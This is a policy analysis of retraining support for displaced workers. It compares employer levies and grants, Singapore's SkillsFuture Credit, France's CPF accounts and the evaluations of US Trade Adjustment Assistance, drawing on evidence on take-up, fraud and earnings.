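Grants have a mixed record even when no levy funds them. From 2002, English pilot schemes offered employers free or cheap courses for staff with few qualifications, and compensation for the hours those staff spent away from work. Abramovsky, Battistin and colleagues (2011), in *Providing Employers with Incentives to Train Low-Skilled Workers*, compared the pilot areas with others and found no statistically significant increase in training over the first three years. They concluded that much of the money paid for training that employers would have provided anyway.

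In the Netherlands, employers could once claim an extra tax deduction for training workers aged 40 or over. Leuven and Oosterbeek (2004), in *Evaluating the Effect of Tax Deductions on Training*, found that workers just past 40 were 15 to 20 percent more likely to get training than those just under 40. Most of the difference came from firms postponing courses until workers turned 40, so a simple comparison of the two age groups would overstate how much the deduction increased training.

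The most encouraging result comes from Michigan, which gave one-time grants to manufacturers with 500 or fewer employees that were bringing in new technology. Holzer, Block and colleagues (1993), in *Are Training Subsidies for Firms Effective?*, compared firms that received a grant with firms that applied too late, a good comparison because both groups wanted the money. Training hours rose sharply in the year of the grant, but the increase did not last. The Michigan grants may have done better than the English ones because the firms needed training for their new equipment and, being small, probably had less cash to pay for it. A small insurer installing AI software is in a similar position, so a levy that reserved its grants for such firms would have a better chance of increasing training than one that refunds large employers.

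### Why the money stays with the workers a firm keeps

In all these schemes, employers choose who trains, and even a very generous grant won't lead a firm to choose someone it is about to dismiss. Neither will a reclaimable levy, because the firm will spend its account on workers it expects to keep.

The English rules on short courses also exclude displaced workers directly. Under the *Apprenticeship unit funding rules, April 2026 to 31 July 2026* (2026), a learner's employment contract had to last at least as long as the course, so a worker with four weeks' notice could not start a twelve-week course. If a learner lost her job halfway through, funding stopped and the training provider could not continue teaching her unless a new employer agreed that it needed the skill. When an MP asked how the reformed levy would help adults retrain, the minister Lilian Greenwood pointed to these courses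 and described them as support for "employed learners" (UK Parliament, *Growth and Skills Levy*, 2026).

England already has a better rule for apprentices. The *Apprenticeship funding rules 2026 2027* let an apprentice who is made redundant continue training without an employer. If she has completed at least 75 percent of the training period or has less than six months left, the government pays all the remaining costs, even if she takes an unrelated job. Otherwise it pays for up to 12 weeks while she looks for a new employer. Payments from the old employer's levy account stop on the day she leaves, so the cost moves to the public.

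The government could extend this idea to workers who had not started a course when they were laid off. A redundancy notice would entitle each worker to a fixed sum from the levy, to spend within a year or so on any approved course without an employer's signature. Training providers already check these notices for apprentices, so proving eligibility would be fairly simple.

The sum would have to come from a common fund, because the levy on one person's wages is too small. On a £30,000 salary, 0.5 percent is £150 a year, so ten years of payments would cover two of the £750 AI courses but not the £2,100 welding course. Milburn wants the Treasury to stop keeping hundreds of millions of pounds of levy revenue, and each £100 million would buy 10,000 courses at £10,000 each. Displaced workers would have to compete for that money, because he has other uses in mind for apprenticeship funds, mostly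 for young people.

Paying for retraining from the dismissing firm's own levy account would be fairer to other employers, but it would give the firm a reason to report layoffs as resignations. It would also fail when the account is empty or the firm is too small to pay the levy. A common fund would remove that reason to disguise layoffs, but the firms that dismiss the most people would draw the most from other employers' contributions.

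## Do personal training accounts reach the workers who need them?

Unlike a levy, a training account puts the money in the worker's own name. She can spend it on the approved courses she chooses without a manager's signature, and she keeps the balance after a layoff. French employees build up a balance for each year they work and keep it when they change employer or lose their job, according to a guide from the trade union confederation CGT (2026).

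The account pays fees, but fees are only part of the cost. Suppose the $10,000 course again consists of $4,000 in fees and $6,000 in income that the worker gives up while she studies. She gains from enrolling if:

chance of a job that uses the skill × gain from the skill > (fees − account) + income given up

If she finds such a job, the skill is worth $12,000 to her. If she thinks she has a 50 percent chance, she expects to gain $6,000, far less than the full cost. A $4,000 account covers the fees but only gets her to break-even. A grant that also replaced half of her lost income would cut her cost to $3,000 and make the course clearly worth taking. With the account, advice that led her to a course with a 70 percent chance of a job would also make training worthwhile, because she would then expect to gain $8,400. If the course gave her only a 25 percent chance, she would lose money on average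 even if the account covered the fees.

Lost income, poor information and weak courses affect people with and without jobs differently. An employee can often keep her pay by studying in the evening. In France she may have to, because she needs her employer's agreement to use her account during working hours, according to Centre Inffo, an information service on vocational training. The account lets her pay for a course without the firm's approval, but the firm can still refuse her the time to take it. A displaced worker has the time but no wage, and every month in class delays her next job.

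### Singapore's SkillsFuture Credit

Singapore gives every citizen an account at 25 and adds far more money at 40. In *Career Impact of SkillsFuture Credits, Mid-Career Training Allowance and Level-Up Programme* (2025), Singapore's Ministry of Education explained that people over 40 finished their education long ago and give up more when they take a long course. These are the main kinds of support as they stood in late 2026, with the expired top-up for comparison:

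| Support | Who can get it | Amount | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening credit (from 2016) | Citizens from age 25 | S$500 | None |
| One-off top-up (2020) | Citizens who were 25 or over | S$500 | Expired on 31 December 2025 |
| Mid-career credit (from 2024) | Citizens from age 40 | S$4,000 | None |
| Allowance for full-time training (from 2025) | Citizens from age 40 with some income in the past 12 months | Half of average pay, between S$300 and S$3,000 a month | 24 months in a lifetime |
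| Allowance for part-time training (from March 2026) | Employed citizens from age 40 | S$300 a month | Counts towards the same 24 months |
| Jobseeker Support (from 2025) | Citizens and permanent residents from age 21 who lost a job involuntarily and earned S$5,000 a month or less | Up to S$6,000 in total | Six months, then a three-year wait |

The credit covers the fees that remain after a separate subsidy of up to 70 percent, or up to 90 percent for citizens aged 40 and over. With the full subsidy, a 45-year-old would owe S$1,000 on a S$10,000 course, so her S$4,000 credit would cover four such courses. This helps explain why people have used so little of their credit. In the first year of the mid-career credit, about 36,000 people claimed about S$24 million, or roughly S$670 each.

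Citizens can spend the opening S$500 on a wide range of courses, including ones they take for personal interest, and on about 360 approved examinations. The government limits the S$4,000 to courses it expects to improve job prospects. SkillsFuture Singapore, which has run the credit, counts about 9,000 of these courses. They include degrees and diplomas, workplace literacy and numeracy, and career transition programmes, which combine up to a year of training with help finding a job. A new body, the Skills and Workforce Development Agency, launched more than 200 AI courses in September 2026. Citizens who attend one also get six months' free use of selected AI tools (Tan, 2026, *Singapore launches over 200 AI courses*).

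### Who spends the money

For years, most eligible people did not use the credit. About 30 percent had used it by late 2022, according to the ministry's reply *Usage of SkillsFuture Credits and Effectiveness of Training Received* (2022). The share passed a third in 2024 and reached about 46 percent by the end of 2025.

The pattern by age also changed. In 2022 people in their thirties were the most likely to use the credit, at 36 percent, compared with 33 percent of those in their forties and 30 percent of those in their fifties. The ministry reported in *Breakdown of SkillsFuture Credit Utilisation by Age* (2026) that by the end of 2025, 55 percent of people aged 40 to 59 had used it, compared with 53 percent of those aged 25 to 39. Only 34 percent of people aged 60 and over had done so. The S$4,000 credit probably helped those aged 40 to 59 catch up.

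Part of the late rise came from a deadline. The government let the 2020 top-up expire to push people into acting, and many waited until the last moment:

| Date | Share of eligible people who had used the 2020 top-up |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% |
| End of September 2025 | about 30% |
| 31 December 2025 | about 40% |

About one eligible person in ten used the top-up in its last three months, compared with about one in 25 over the previous ten months. The early figures come from The New Paper's *690,000 S'poreans have used $500 SkillsFuture Credit top-up* (2024) and Chan's *More than 70% of Singaporeans have yet to use SkillsFuture credit top-up* (2025), and the later ones from the ministry. Nobody has published a comparison of the courses people took in the rush with those they took earlier. The most popular subjects across 2025 were computing, food and drink, and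 security work, according to SkillsFuture Singapore's *More Than 1 in 2 Eligible Singaporeans Aged 30-75 Utilised SkillsFuture Credit* (2026).

A deadline doesn't suit a fund meant to protect people against losing their jobs. About 60 percent of eligible people let the top-up lapse, and any of them who lost a job in January 2026 had S$500 less to retrain with. The money would have mattered most to those under 40, who did not have the S$4,000 credit.

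Some people had good reasons not to use the credit. In *Reasons for Low Take-Up Rate of $500 SkillsFuture Credit Top-Up* (2025), the ministry noted that employers had paid for the training of about 241,000 people in 2024, and that others could not spare time from work or family. But the ministry told an MP in *Data on Profile of Persons with Forfeited SkillsFuture Credits* (2026) that it does not track use by income, so the figures can't show whether the credit reaches people who could not have paid for a course themselves.

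### What the government told Parliament

In September 2025, MPs asked the ministry whether people who used the credit went on to find jobs. The ministry answered with figures for the career transition programmes. Of almost 4,300 trainees who were unemployed before joining one between June 2022 and December 2024, about 55 percent found a job within six months of finishing.

That figure covers people who completed one kind of intensive course, whether or not they paid with credit, and the ministry gave no comparison group. Singapore's retrenched workers in general find work at about the same rate. EconoTimes's *Singapore Weighs Longer Jobless Aid as Re-employment Slows* (2026) reports that 54.9 percent of laid-off residents had found work within six months, according to second-quarter figures for 2026, down from 60.7 percent a quarter earlier. The two rates are hard to compare because a trainee's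 six months begin only after the course. She may have been out of work for a year by then, and long-term unemployed people are usually harder to place, so 55 percent could be a good result or a poor one.

In November 2025, MPs asked again, and the ministry gave no job-finding rate. In *Effectiveness of SkillsFuture Credit and SkillsFuture Programmes in Delivering Employment Outcomes* (2025), it replied that the opening S$500 was meant to encourage lifelong learning, not to be immediately relevant to work. In another reply that month, *Future Plans Towards Education and Training Initiatives* (2025), it cited wage gains of 6 to 11 percent for polytechnic and technical-institute graduates who combined further study with a job, compared with classmates who went straight to work. That is limited evidence of how retraining would affect a 45-year-old claims handler.

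Later figures for career transition programmes are slightly lower. SkillsFuture Singapore reported that 51 percent of 15,000 people who finished one by June 2025 had found a new role within six months. Singapore's Ministry of Education (2026) reported a rate of 44 percent among 8,000 people who finished computing programmes by March 2025, but it had not tracked their wages. The lower rate for computing matters because it is the most popular subject among credit users. Singapore's Career Conversion Programmes avoid the risk of training without a job to follow, because an employer hires each worker before the training starts.

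### Did the credit lead more people to train?

Workers on short contracts are a good group to study because their employers have little reason to train them. Sheng and Lin (2023), in *The Impact of Singapore's SkillsFuture Credit on Training Participation*, used a national survey of 5,996 randomly chosen residents, interviewed face to face between October 2021 and August 2022. Among the 4,333 who were at least 25 and in the labour force, they estimated how the odds of having used the credit in the past year varied with type of contract, holding age, sex, occupation and firm size constant.

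The odds of using the credit were 1.97 times as high for workers on contracts of under two years as for permanent employees. The ratio of the shares who used it is lower, though the two ratios are close when few people use it. If 10 percent of permanent employees had used the credit, that would imply that about 18 percent of similar short-contract workers had too. Casual workers and the self-employed were no more likely than permanent employees to use it.

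| Type of worker | Trained for work in the past year | Employer paid for at least some of it | Would have trained without the credit | Found the credit-funded training relevant to their career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 71% | 63% | 57% | 70% |
| Contract under two years | 63% | 48% | 46% | 58% |
| Casual | 33% | 32% | 46% | 58% |

The third column of percentages measures deadweight based on users' own answers. If those answers are right, the credit caused just over half of the short-contract users to train, but fewer than half of the permanent employees. However, people can misjudge what they would have done without the credit, and some may have wanted to sound grateful or keen.

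The study is weaker evidence than its title suggests. Everyone in it had the credit, so there was no comparison group. Workers on short contracts may use the credit more just because their employers pay for training less often, and they still trained less overall. Lin also worked for SkillsFuture Singapore, which has commissioned a fuller evaluation that Sheng describes in *Evaluation of Adult Education and Training Programmes*. Even so, the results fit the theory that an account helps most where the employer has the least reason to pay. They also suggest that some of the extra training was poorly chosen, since short-contract workers were less likely to find it relevant.

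### What the courses are worth

Singapore has better evidence on the value of its courses than on the credit. In *Returns to Singapore Workforce Skills Qualifications (WSQ) Training*, the Ministry of Trade and Industry studied national qualifications that workers can earn one short module at a time. People who choose to train may be more ambitious than those who don't, and may have done better even without training. So the ministry compared people who trained between 2011 and 2014 with similar people who trained two years later, and measured both groups in the year between.

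Short modules raised real wages by an average of 0.8 percent in the following year, and full qualifications raised them by 5.8 percent. For someone earning S$4,000 a month, that is S$32 or S$232 more a month. People who were out of work when they trained were also more likely to have a job the next year, by 3.5 percentage points after a short module and 2.6 points after a full qualification.

The estimates for people out of work may be too high. The comparison group consists entirely of people who enrolled in a course a year later, and someone who finds a good job has less reason to enrol. The group may therefore contain too many people who were still looking for work.

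The people in the study trained before the credit existed, and some had employers who paid, so these gains don't measure the credit's effect. That effect depends on how many people train because of the credit and how much they gain. If 54 of every 100 users would not otherwise have trained, and each of them gained 0.8 percent, the average gain per user would be about 0.4 percent. It could be smaller because people can spend the opening credit on courses unrelated to work. It could be larger if the mid-career credit gets people to take full qualifications. About 7,000 people used the mid-career credit for full qualifications in its first year, up from about 3,000 who used the older credit for them the year before.

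Workers also have trouble telling a good course from a bad one before they take it. *There are many SkillsFuture courses out there* (Chua Yeow Hwee, The Straits Times, 2026) describes a marketing executive who wants to move to a bank. He can easily find courses in AI prompting, advertising and data analysis, but cannot tell which one the bank would value. Singapore publishes ratings from past learners, and in 2025 about 73 percent of those surveyed thought their training had improved their work to a large extent. These ratings are useful to someone staying in her job, but they are a poor guide to whether a laid-off insurance worker would get hired, because most of the raters already had jobs where they could apply the training.

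### France: more money and more fraud

France puts much more money into its accounts. Since 2019 most private-sector employees have received €500 a year in their Compte Personnel de Formation (CPF), up to a limit of €5,000. Less qualified workers get €800 a year, up to €8,000. People who have never worked get nothing, including the graduate who can't find a first job, whereas Singapore would give her S$500 at 25.

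When the government switched the accounts from hours to euros, it also launched an app that let people book courses directly. Annual course starts rose from 984,000 to nearly 2 million in 2021 and 2022, then settled at 1.3 to 1.4 million in 2023 and 2024, according to *CPF : de lois de finances en décrets* (2026) by FEETS-FO, a French union federation. By the end of 2025, people had taken 9.9 million courses at a cost of €14.6 billion, according to Caisse des Dépôts (2025), the public financial institution that manages the accounts.

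Fraud and aggressive selling by course providers grew along with demand. Workers pay little or nothing for a course, so they have less reason to complain if it is poor, and the government pays without seeing whether any teaching took place. Providers, meanwhile, have a strong incentive to sign people up. When employers pay part of the cost, as they do under most levy schemes, they have a reason to check what they got for their money.

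The government responded with stricter checks and then with charges. From May 2024 users had to pay €100 towards each course. The charge rose to €150 in April 2026, according to *CPF* (2026) by Service Public, the government's information site. Since February 2026 the government has also limited how much of their balance people can spend on some courses, with a limit of €1,500 for certificates in specific skills. For the 2027 budget the labour ministry was considering a charge of up to €350, a questionnaire about the buyer's career plans and a list of priority courses, according to the CFDT, a union confederation that opposes the changes.

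The flat €150 charge is a larger share of the price of cheaper courses, at 38 percent for a €400 course compared with 8 percent for the average CPF course, which costs about €1,780. In July 2026 a report to the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, suggested that the government might eventually replace the flat charge with one proportional to the price. The report also put fighting fraud and improving course quality ahead of further limits on users.

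Displaced workers who register as jobseekers are exempt from the charge. Jobseekers' share of CPF courses rose by 8 percentage points to 42 percent, according to Caisse des Dépôts. This doesn't prove that more of them trained, since their share would also rise if employees bought fewer courses. France compétences (2025), the national training authority, attributed a fall in publicly funded training for jobseekers in 2022 and 2023 mainly to tighter rules against fraud in CPF courses. Some of the lost courses were probably worthless or fake, but the totals don't show how many.

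Employees are also exempt if their employer adds money to the account. This gives employers back part of their veto, because training now costs employees least when their employer agrees to contribute. FEETS-FO objects that companies can use the accounts to pay for training they ought to fund themselves.

### England's accounts of 2000 and 2001

England's Individual Learning Accounts, launched in September 2000, failed faster. They gave discounts of 20 percent on many courses and 80 percent on basic computing and mathematics. Early account holders could also get £150 towards a course if they paid £25 themselves. Ministers had hoped for a million accounts, and people opened more than 2.5 million in little over a year.

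Almost any organization could register as a provider without showing that it could teach. A provider enrolled a learner by entering an account number, and the government then paid the provider the discount. Some providers claimed for courses that nobody took, and others signed people up on the doorstep or obtained account numbers without their owners' knowledge. Ministers closed the scheme in November 2001. Officials later estimated that fraud and abuse had cost about £97 million, roughly a third of the money spent.

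The failure is better evidence about how England ran the scheme than about personal accounts in general. Singapore limits its credit to approved courses, and France still runs a much larger scheme despite fraud. But a government that hurries to set up accounts during a wave of AI layoffs would be tempted to approve providers quickly, as England did. That haste also harms genuine learners, who lose their accounts when the scheme closes.

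### A worker with a job and a worker without one

Unlike any levy, an account lets an employed worker train for a job her employer doesn't offer. She still has a wage, she can study in the evening, and the credit can cover most of her remaining fees. The main weakness is deadweight, since more than half of Singapore's permanent employees would have trained anyway.

The income support that comes with a training account can be worth much more to a displaced worker than the credit in it. Suppose two claims handlers in Singapore, each laid off from a job paying S$6,000 a month, want to take an eligible year-long, full-time course with S$10,000 in fees. With the maximum subsidy, the handler who is 45 owes S$1,000, which her credit covers, and she receives an allowance of S$3,000 a month. Over the year the allowance comes to S$36,000, nine times her mid-career credit. The handler who is 38 owes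 S$3,000, of which her credit covers at most S$500, and she gets no allowance. The older handler would also get no allowance if she spent more than a year looking for work before enrolling, because she must have earned something in the 12 months before the course.

Neither could claim Jobseeker Support, because they earned more than S$5,000 a month. In 2025, more than 10,000 people applied and a little over 4,000 received it (Batam News Asia, 2026). The income limit probably excludes many of the people most exposed to AI. Professionals, managers, executives and technicians are about six in ten of Singapore's workers but nine in ten of those laid off, according to *MOM plans to increase worker support ahead of job market shifts* (Ng, 2026). Jasmin Lau, the acting manpower minister, told reporters that global events such as tariffs explained most of the restructuring behind the layoffs, and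 that AI was not yet displacing workers, though it was making some firms slower to hire.

Lau also noted that most employers who hire from another industry now want the worker to retrain first. That makes support during the course more important, because workers have to finish it before a new employer pays them. The government is considering removing age limits on some schemes and giving more help to middle-income workers, which would narrow the gap between the two claims handlers. So far, help with fees has reached many more people than help with living costs. About 606,000 people took government-supported training in Singapore in 2025, and 5,300 received the allowance for full-time study.

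## What did Trade Adjustment Assistance do for displaced workers?

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) paid displaced workers' course fees and helped with their living costs, but only if they had lost their jobs to foreign trade. It grew out of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. President Kennedy argued at the time that workers hurt by imports should not bear the full burden of a policy that benefited the country. The Trade Act of 1974 gave the programme the basic form it kept. TAA is the largest and longest-running American attempt to retrain displaced workers, and its two main evaluations had different findings on whether it worked.

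### From petition to classroom

Before workers could receive Trade Adjustment Assistance, someone had to petition the Labor Department within a year of the layoff. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, found that groups of three or more workers filed 38 percent of petitions, employers 36 percent, and unions and state career centres 13 percent each. Filing a petition cost an employer almost nothing because taxpayers paid for the assistance.

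An investigator in Washington then decided whether trade had caused the layoff. Investigators looked for imports that had cut the plant's sales, production that had moved abroad, or a supplier or customer hurt in one of those ways. They could subpoena the firm's records and usually decided within 60 days. An approval covered everyone who lost a job at the plant over about three years, no matter who had filed the petition. From 1974 to 2016, petitions covered an estimated 8.2 million workers, and investigators approved about 63 percent of them.

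The state then got the workers' names from the employer and wrote to them, and each worker had to apply at a local office. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) reports that the rules adopted in 2002 gave workers until eight weeks after the approval or 16 weeks after the layoff, whichever came later, to enrol in training. Some officials thought this rushed people into choosing a course, but offices granted so many waivers that the deadline hardly sped anyone up.

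A worker who completed this process could receive far more than a training account would give her. TAA paid for up to two years of training, or longer if she needed remedial classes, at a median of $7,500 a year. When her ordinary unemployment benefit ran out, usually after 26 weeks, she could draw a weekly allowance of the same amount while she trained, with a median of about $15,000 a year. Under the programme's last rules, the two benefits could last up to 130 weeks in total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022). Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could choose wage insurance, which temporarily replaced part of their lost pay.

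This is close to the support that covered all the claims handler's fees and half her lost income, which made the $10,000 course clearly worth taking. But she could have received it only if her insurer had sent her work abroad, and only in the years when the law covered service workers as well as factory workers. If the insurer had automated her work instead, she would have received nothing from TAA.

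D'Amico and Schochet estimate that about half of eligible workers took part in TAA. More than 90 percent of participants drew the allowance, and about half of them took TAA-funded training, so about one in four eligible workers received it. Eligible workers who did not take part worked and earned about as much over the next two years as similar people who were not eligible. Many had probably found jobs before they needed more help.

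Most trainees took short vocational courses. Between 2001 and 2007, the jobs they most often trained for included computer operator, office clerk, transcribing-machine operator, medical assistant and nursing aide. Many men's clothing workers trained as sewing machine operators, which tied them more closely to an industry that was already losing jobs.

### Participants compared with similar claimants

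In *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012) followed participants from 26 states, most of whom had lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006. The comparison group was people in the same areas who had claimed unemployment benefits at about the same time but were not eligible for TAA. The two groups were similar in age, schooling, earlier pay, time in the old job and many other respects. The researchers could not run a randomized trial because the law entitled every eligible worker to help.

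TAA participants trained much more than the comparison group. About 66 percent took some education or training, compared with 27 percent, and they spent an average of 49 weeks on it, compared with six. By the end of the study, 51 percent had gained a certificate or degree, compared with 21 percent. But the extra training had not raised their pay. In the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants worked 33 weeks, two fewer than the comparison group, and earned about $3,300 less. Younger participants had roughly caught up by the middle of the third year, while older ones stayed behind throughout.

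Among trainees who had trained for an occupation and were working in the fourth year, only 37 percent had a job in that occupation. The share was more than half for those who trained as healthcare practitioners or for production or transport jobs, and about a third for those who trained for office work.

The comparison is probably unfair to TAA. The weekly allowance began only when ordinary unemployment benefits ran out, so most participants had been without work for months, while the comparison group included people who had found a job within weeks. Schochet and colleagues therefore also compared participants with people who had used up their unemployment benefits. By the end of the four years, participants were more likely than this group to have a job and earned about as much.

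The second comparison may be biased in TAA's favor. Some participants could have found work sooner but used up their benefits because they knew more support would follow. Even without training, they would have done better than the typical person who ran out of benefits. D'Amico and Schochet treat the two results as lower and upper limits, which would put TAA's effect on fourth-year earnings between a loss of $3,300 and zero.

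### Workers with lenient or strict investigators

Hyman avoided this problem by using differences in how often investigators approved petitions. Supervisors assigned petitions mainly by investigators' workloads, so two plants in the same industry could have different chances of approval for reasons unrelated to their workers.

For each case, he measured the investigator's leniency as the share of other cases that the investigator approved. Workers whose investigator was 10 percentage points more lenient were about 6 points more likely to get approval. He then compared the workers' later earnings and scaled up the difference. Suppose the workers with the more lenient investigator later earned an average of $600 more a year. If only approval can explain the gap, and the greater leniency led to approval for only 6 more workers in every 100, then approval was worth $600 ÷ 0.06, or $10,000 a year,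 to each of those 6.

This method works only if an investigator's leniency is otherwise unrelated to the workers. Supervisors also considered investigators' experience with an industry when assigning cases, so Hyman adjusted for the industry and the investigator's record in it. After these adjustments, workers' earlier pay, age and schooling were almost unrelated to the investigator's leniency.

The data covered about 300,000 workers in 24 states and the District of Columbia, all of whom had earned less than $50,000 a year. Workers whose plants were approved for assistance earned about $10,000 less while they trained, but ten years after the decision they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers whose plants were not approved. Roughly two-thirds of the gain came from being employed more of the time and one-third from higher pay. The yearly gain was largest soon after training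 and had disappeared by the tenth year.

In places with high unemployment, approval also made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local job market and 28 percentage points more likely to change industry. This may partly explain why TAA helped, since retraining does little for workers who stay where few employers are hiring.

There is good reason to doubt the size of the gain. The $50,000 is an average over everyone at an approved plant, including people who never used TAA. If half of them took part and the rest gained nothing, as D'Amico and Schochet's results suggest, participants must have gained about $100,000 each on average. That is nearly four times the $26,880 these workers typically earned in a year before the layoff, which is a lot to expect from mostly short vocational courses. Hyman accepts that the effect on participants must be larger than his average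 but does not estimate it.

### Why the evaluations disagree

| | Schochet and colleagues | Hyman |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | People who took part, and similar claimants who were not eligible | Everyone at plants with lenient or strict investigators, whether or not they took part |
| Period | Most job losses in 2005 and 2006 | Layoffs between 1990 and 2011 |
| Follow-up | Four years | Ten years |
| Effect on earnings | $3,300 lower in the fourth year, or no different | About $50,000 higher over ten years, with no yearly gain by the end |
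| Question | Did participants do better than similar unemployed people? | What difference did approval make where the decision could have gone either way? |

Much of the disagreement comes from who was in each group. In Hyman's data, a simple comparison shows workers at approved plants earning $964 a year less after training than workers at rejected plants, but when he used the investigators' leniency instead, they earned $10,256 a year more. The workers and years were the same, so the reversal must come from the method. Workers at approved plants probably had worse prospects to begin with, because trade was shrinking their industries. Schochet and colleagues' matching can correct for differences such as age and earlier pay, but not for everything that makes it hard for a particular person to find work.

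The recession that began in late 2007 also hurt participants in the earlier evaluation more than the comparison group. About half of the trainees finished their courses after it began, while most of the others had gone back to work before jobs became scarce. The workers in Hyman's study lost their jobs over two decades of good and bad years, so one recession affects those results less.

D'Amico and Schochet suggested that four years of follow-up might be too short for long courses to pay off. But Hyman found the largest gains soon after training, so if his results applied to their participants, a gain should have been visible by the fourth year.

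The evaluations also seem to conflict on education. Schochet and colleagues found that TAA raised the share of people with new credentials by 30 percentage points, while Hyman found no effect on formal education. Both could be right, because Hyman's records use only four broad levels of schooling, and the level is estimated for most people, so a vocational certificate would usually not show up. The results on moving are harder to reconcile. Schochet and colleagues found only a very small effect, perhaps because few places were hiring during the recession.

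Schochet and colleagues' sample better represents the people TAA served, because their states had about 90 percent of eligible workers. Hyman's states leave out Michigan, Ohio and Wisconsin, and he could match only about 13 percent of the plants with petitions to the earnings records. His method also measures the effect only for plants where investigators could disagree about the cause of the layoff. But his comparison is much better at separating the effect of TAA from differences between the workers who used it and those who didn't. TAA therefore probably helped workers more than Schochet and colleagues' matched comparison suggests, but by less than $100,000 per participant.

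### Was it worth the money?

D'Amico and Schochet estimated that TAA cost society $53,802 more per participant than it returned. Participants lost $26,837 of this, mainly in earnings they gave up, and everyone else lost the rest. To make up their loss, participants would have to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the main comparison group from the fifth year until they retired. Hyman's results give little reason to expect a gain that lasts until retirement. However, the calculation leaves out any contribution TAA made to winning votes for freer trade, and D'Amico and Schochet think even a modest contribution would outweigh the programme's costs.

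Hyman found a better return, but it depends on how much taxes harm the economy. Raising a dollar in tax can cost the economy more than a dollar because people change how they work and spend to avoid the tax, and he tried several values for this extra cost. He treated the weekly allowance as a transfer from taxpayers to workers, not a cost to society. He still counted the extra cost of raising the money for it, plus 34.5 cents per dollar for the time people might spend out of work because of the allowance. He put training at about $6,180 a year and income support at $13,180.

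| Extra cost of each tax dollar | Cost to society of two years' support, before lost earnings | Yearly rate of return |
|---|---|---|
| None | $21,500 | 17.0% |
| 25 cents | $31,100 | 9.1% |
| 50 cents | $40,800 | 4.0% |
| 75 cents | $50,500 | 0.0% |
| $1 | $60,200 | −3.0% |

The $50,000 gain is net of the earnings that workers gave up. At an extra cost of 75 cents, it roughly equals the cost of the support, so the return is zero. Hyman's preferred range for the return, 0 to 9.1 percent, covers extra costs of 25 to 75 cents. He regards this range as a lower limit because it compares the average gain across all approved workers with TAA's spending per participant. He also notes that it leaves out the cost of any further layoffs a firm might make during the two years an approval lasted, knowing that taxpayers would support the workers.

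The estimated return to the worker, who pays none of the public cost, was 49.5 percent a year, so the programme could be an excellent investment for participants but only a fair one for the country.

### Why the gain faded

Hyman thinks the gain disappeared because the skills went out of date. Most courses taught what employers wanted at the time. Software has since taken over much of the work of computer operators and transcribing-machine operators, two of the most common jobs people trained for. In states where courses were longer than the median, the gain did not fade.

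The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gain itself. The states with long courses were not chosen at random, and they may also have had better colleges or more jobs. D'Amico and Schochet found that the length of training did not seem to affect later outcomes, although four years may be too soon to see a gain fade. The gap could also have closed because the other workers caught up. Most of the gain came from working more often, and that advantage ends when the others find jobs too, even if the skill is still just as useful.

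If Hyman is right, retraining is a much worse investment when skills become outdated quickly. Suppose a worker gives up $10,000 during training and then earns $12,000 more in the first year. If that gain shrinks evenly to nothing over nine years, it totals $60,000, leaving her $50,000 ahead. If it shrinks evenly to nothing over four years, it totals $30,000, leaving her $20,000 ahead. The course would still benefit her, but society would lose even if the taxes that fund it did no economic harm, because two years of support cost $21,500 on Hyman's figures.

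A government could pay for longer courses that teach more durable skills, as Hyman's comparison of states suggests, or for shorter ones. If a one-year course gave the same four-year advantage, the support would cost about $10,700 and the worker would give up about $5,000, so her net gain of $25,000 would easily justify the expense. But this assumes she could learn as much in half the time.

### The halt in 2022 and the bills to revive it

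Congress last renewed TAA in 2015 and set an end date. On 1 July 2021 the rules tightened for new petitions, excluding service workers and most factory workers whose jobs moved to countries without a US free trade agreement, such as China. On 1 July 2022 the Labor Department had to stop approving petitions. Existing participants could continue, but people still employed at approved plants on that date got nothing if they lost their jobs later. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025) lists about 1,925 such workers at the appliance maker Electrolux in Tennessee alone.

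Petitions kept arriving anyway, and by March 2025 the U.S. Department of Labor had 1,147 waiting, covering 192,296 workers by the petitioners' own estimates. If investigators had approved the usual 63 percent and half of those workers had taken part, only about 60,000 would have received support. In May 2025 the department shut its online petition system and told people to use fax or email, although it still cannot rule on petitions.

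A Senate bill to renew the programme through 2031 went to the Finance Committee on 10 April 2025 (U.S. Senate, 2025). An earlier version won bipartisan support in that committee but then stalled, according to *Fetterman, Colleagues Push to Revive Successful Program and Defend American Workers* (Office of Sen. John Fetterman, 2025). Fetterman's office also warned that the last participants' benefits would run out in 2026.

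In March 2026, House Democrats introduced their own bill, which would renew TAA for seven years and make it more generous. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026) would let a single worker file a petition. Trade would only have to have contributed to the layoff, rather than "contributed importantly" as the old law required. The looser test would spare investigators some of the hardest judgements, though a similar test might be harder to apply to AI. Workers could also draw the allowance for longer, and training providers would need a record of placing people in jobs. The placement requirement addresses one of the programme's clearest weaknesses, since few trainees found work in the occupation they had trained for.

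LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026) page listed 29 sponsors in September, all Democrats, and no action since the bill went to the House Ways and Means Committee on the day it was introduced. Both bills will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027.

Opponents and supporters of the programme can each cite an evaluation. In *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Muhlhausen (2013) cited the 2012 evaluation to argue that the programme was ineffective and costly. *Sánchez introduces bill to renew Trade Adjustment Assistance, help displaced workers* (2026), from the office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, states that participants earned $50,000 more over ten years than non-participants. It omits that the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period and that the figure is an average for everyone at approved plants.

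In October 2026, four Democratic senators took a different approach and proposed an overhaul of unemployment benefits. Their *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would raise and lengthen ordinary benefits and add a pilot scholarship program and a "transition wage" for people who retrain.

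## Which kinds of retraining raise earnings after a job loss?

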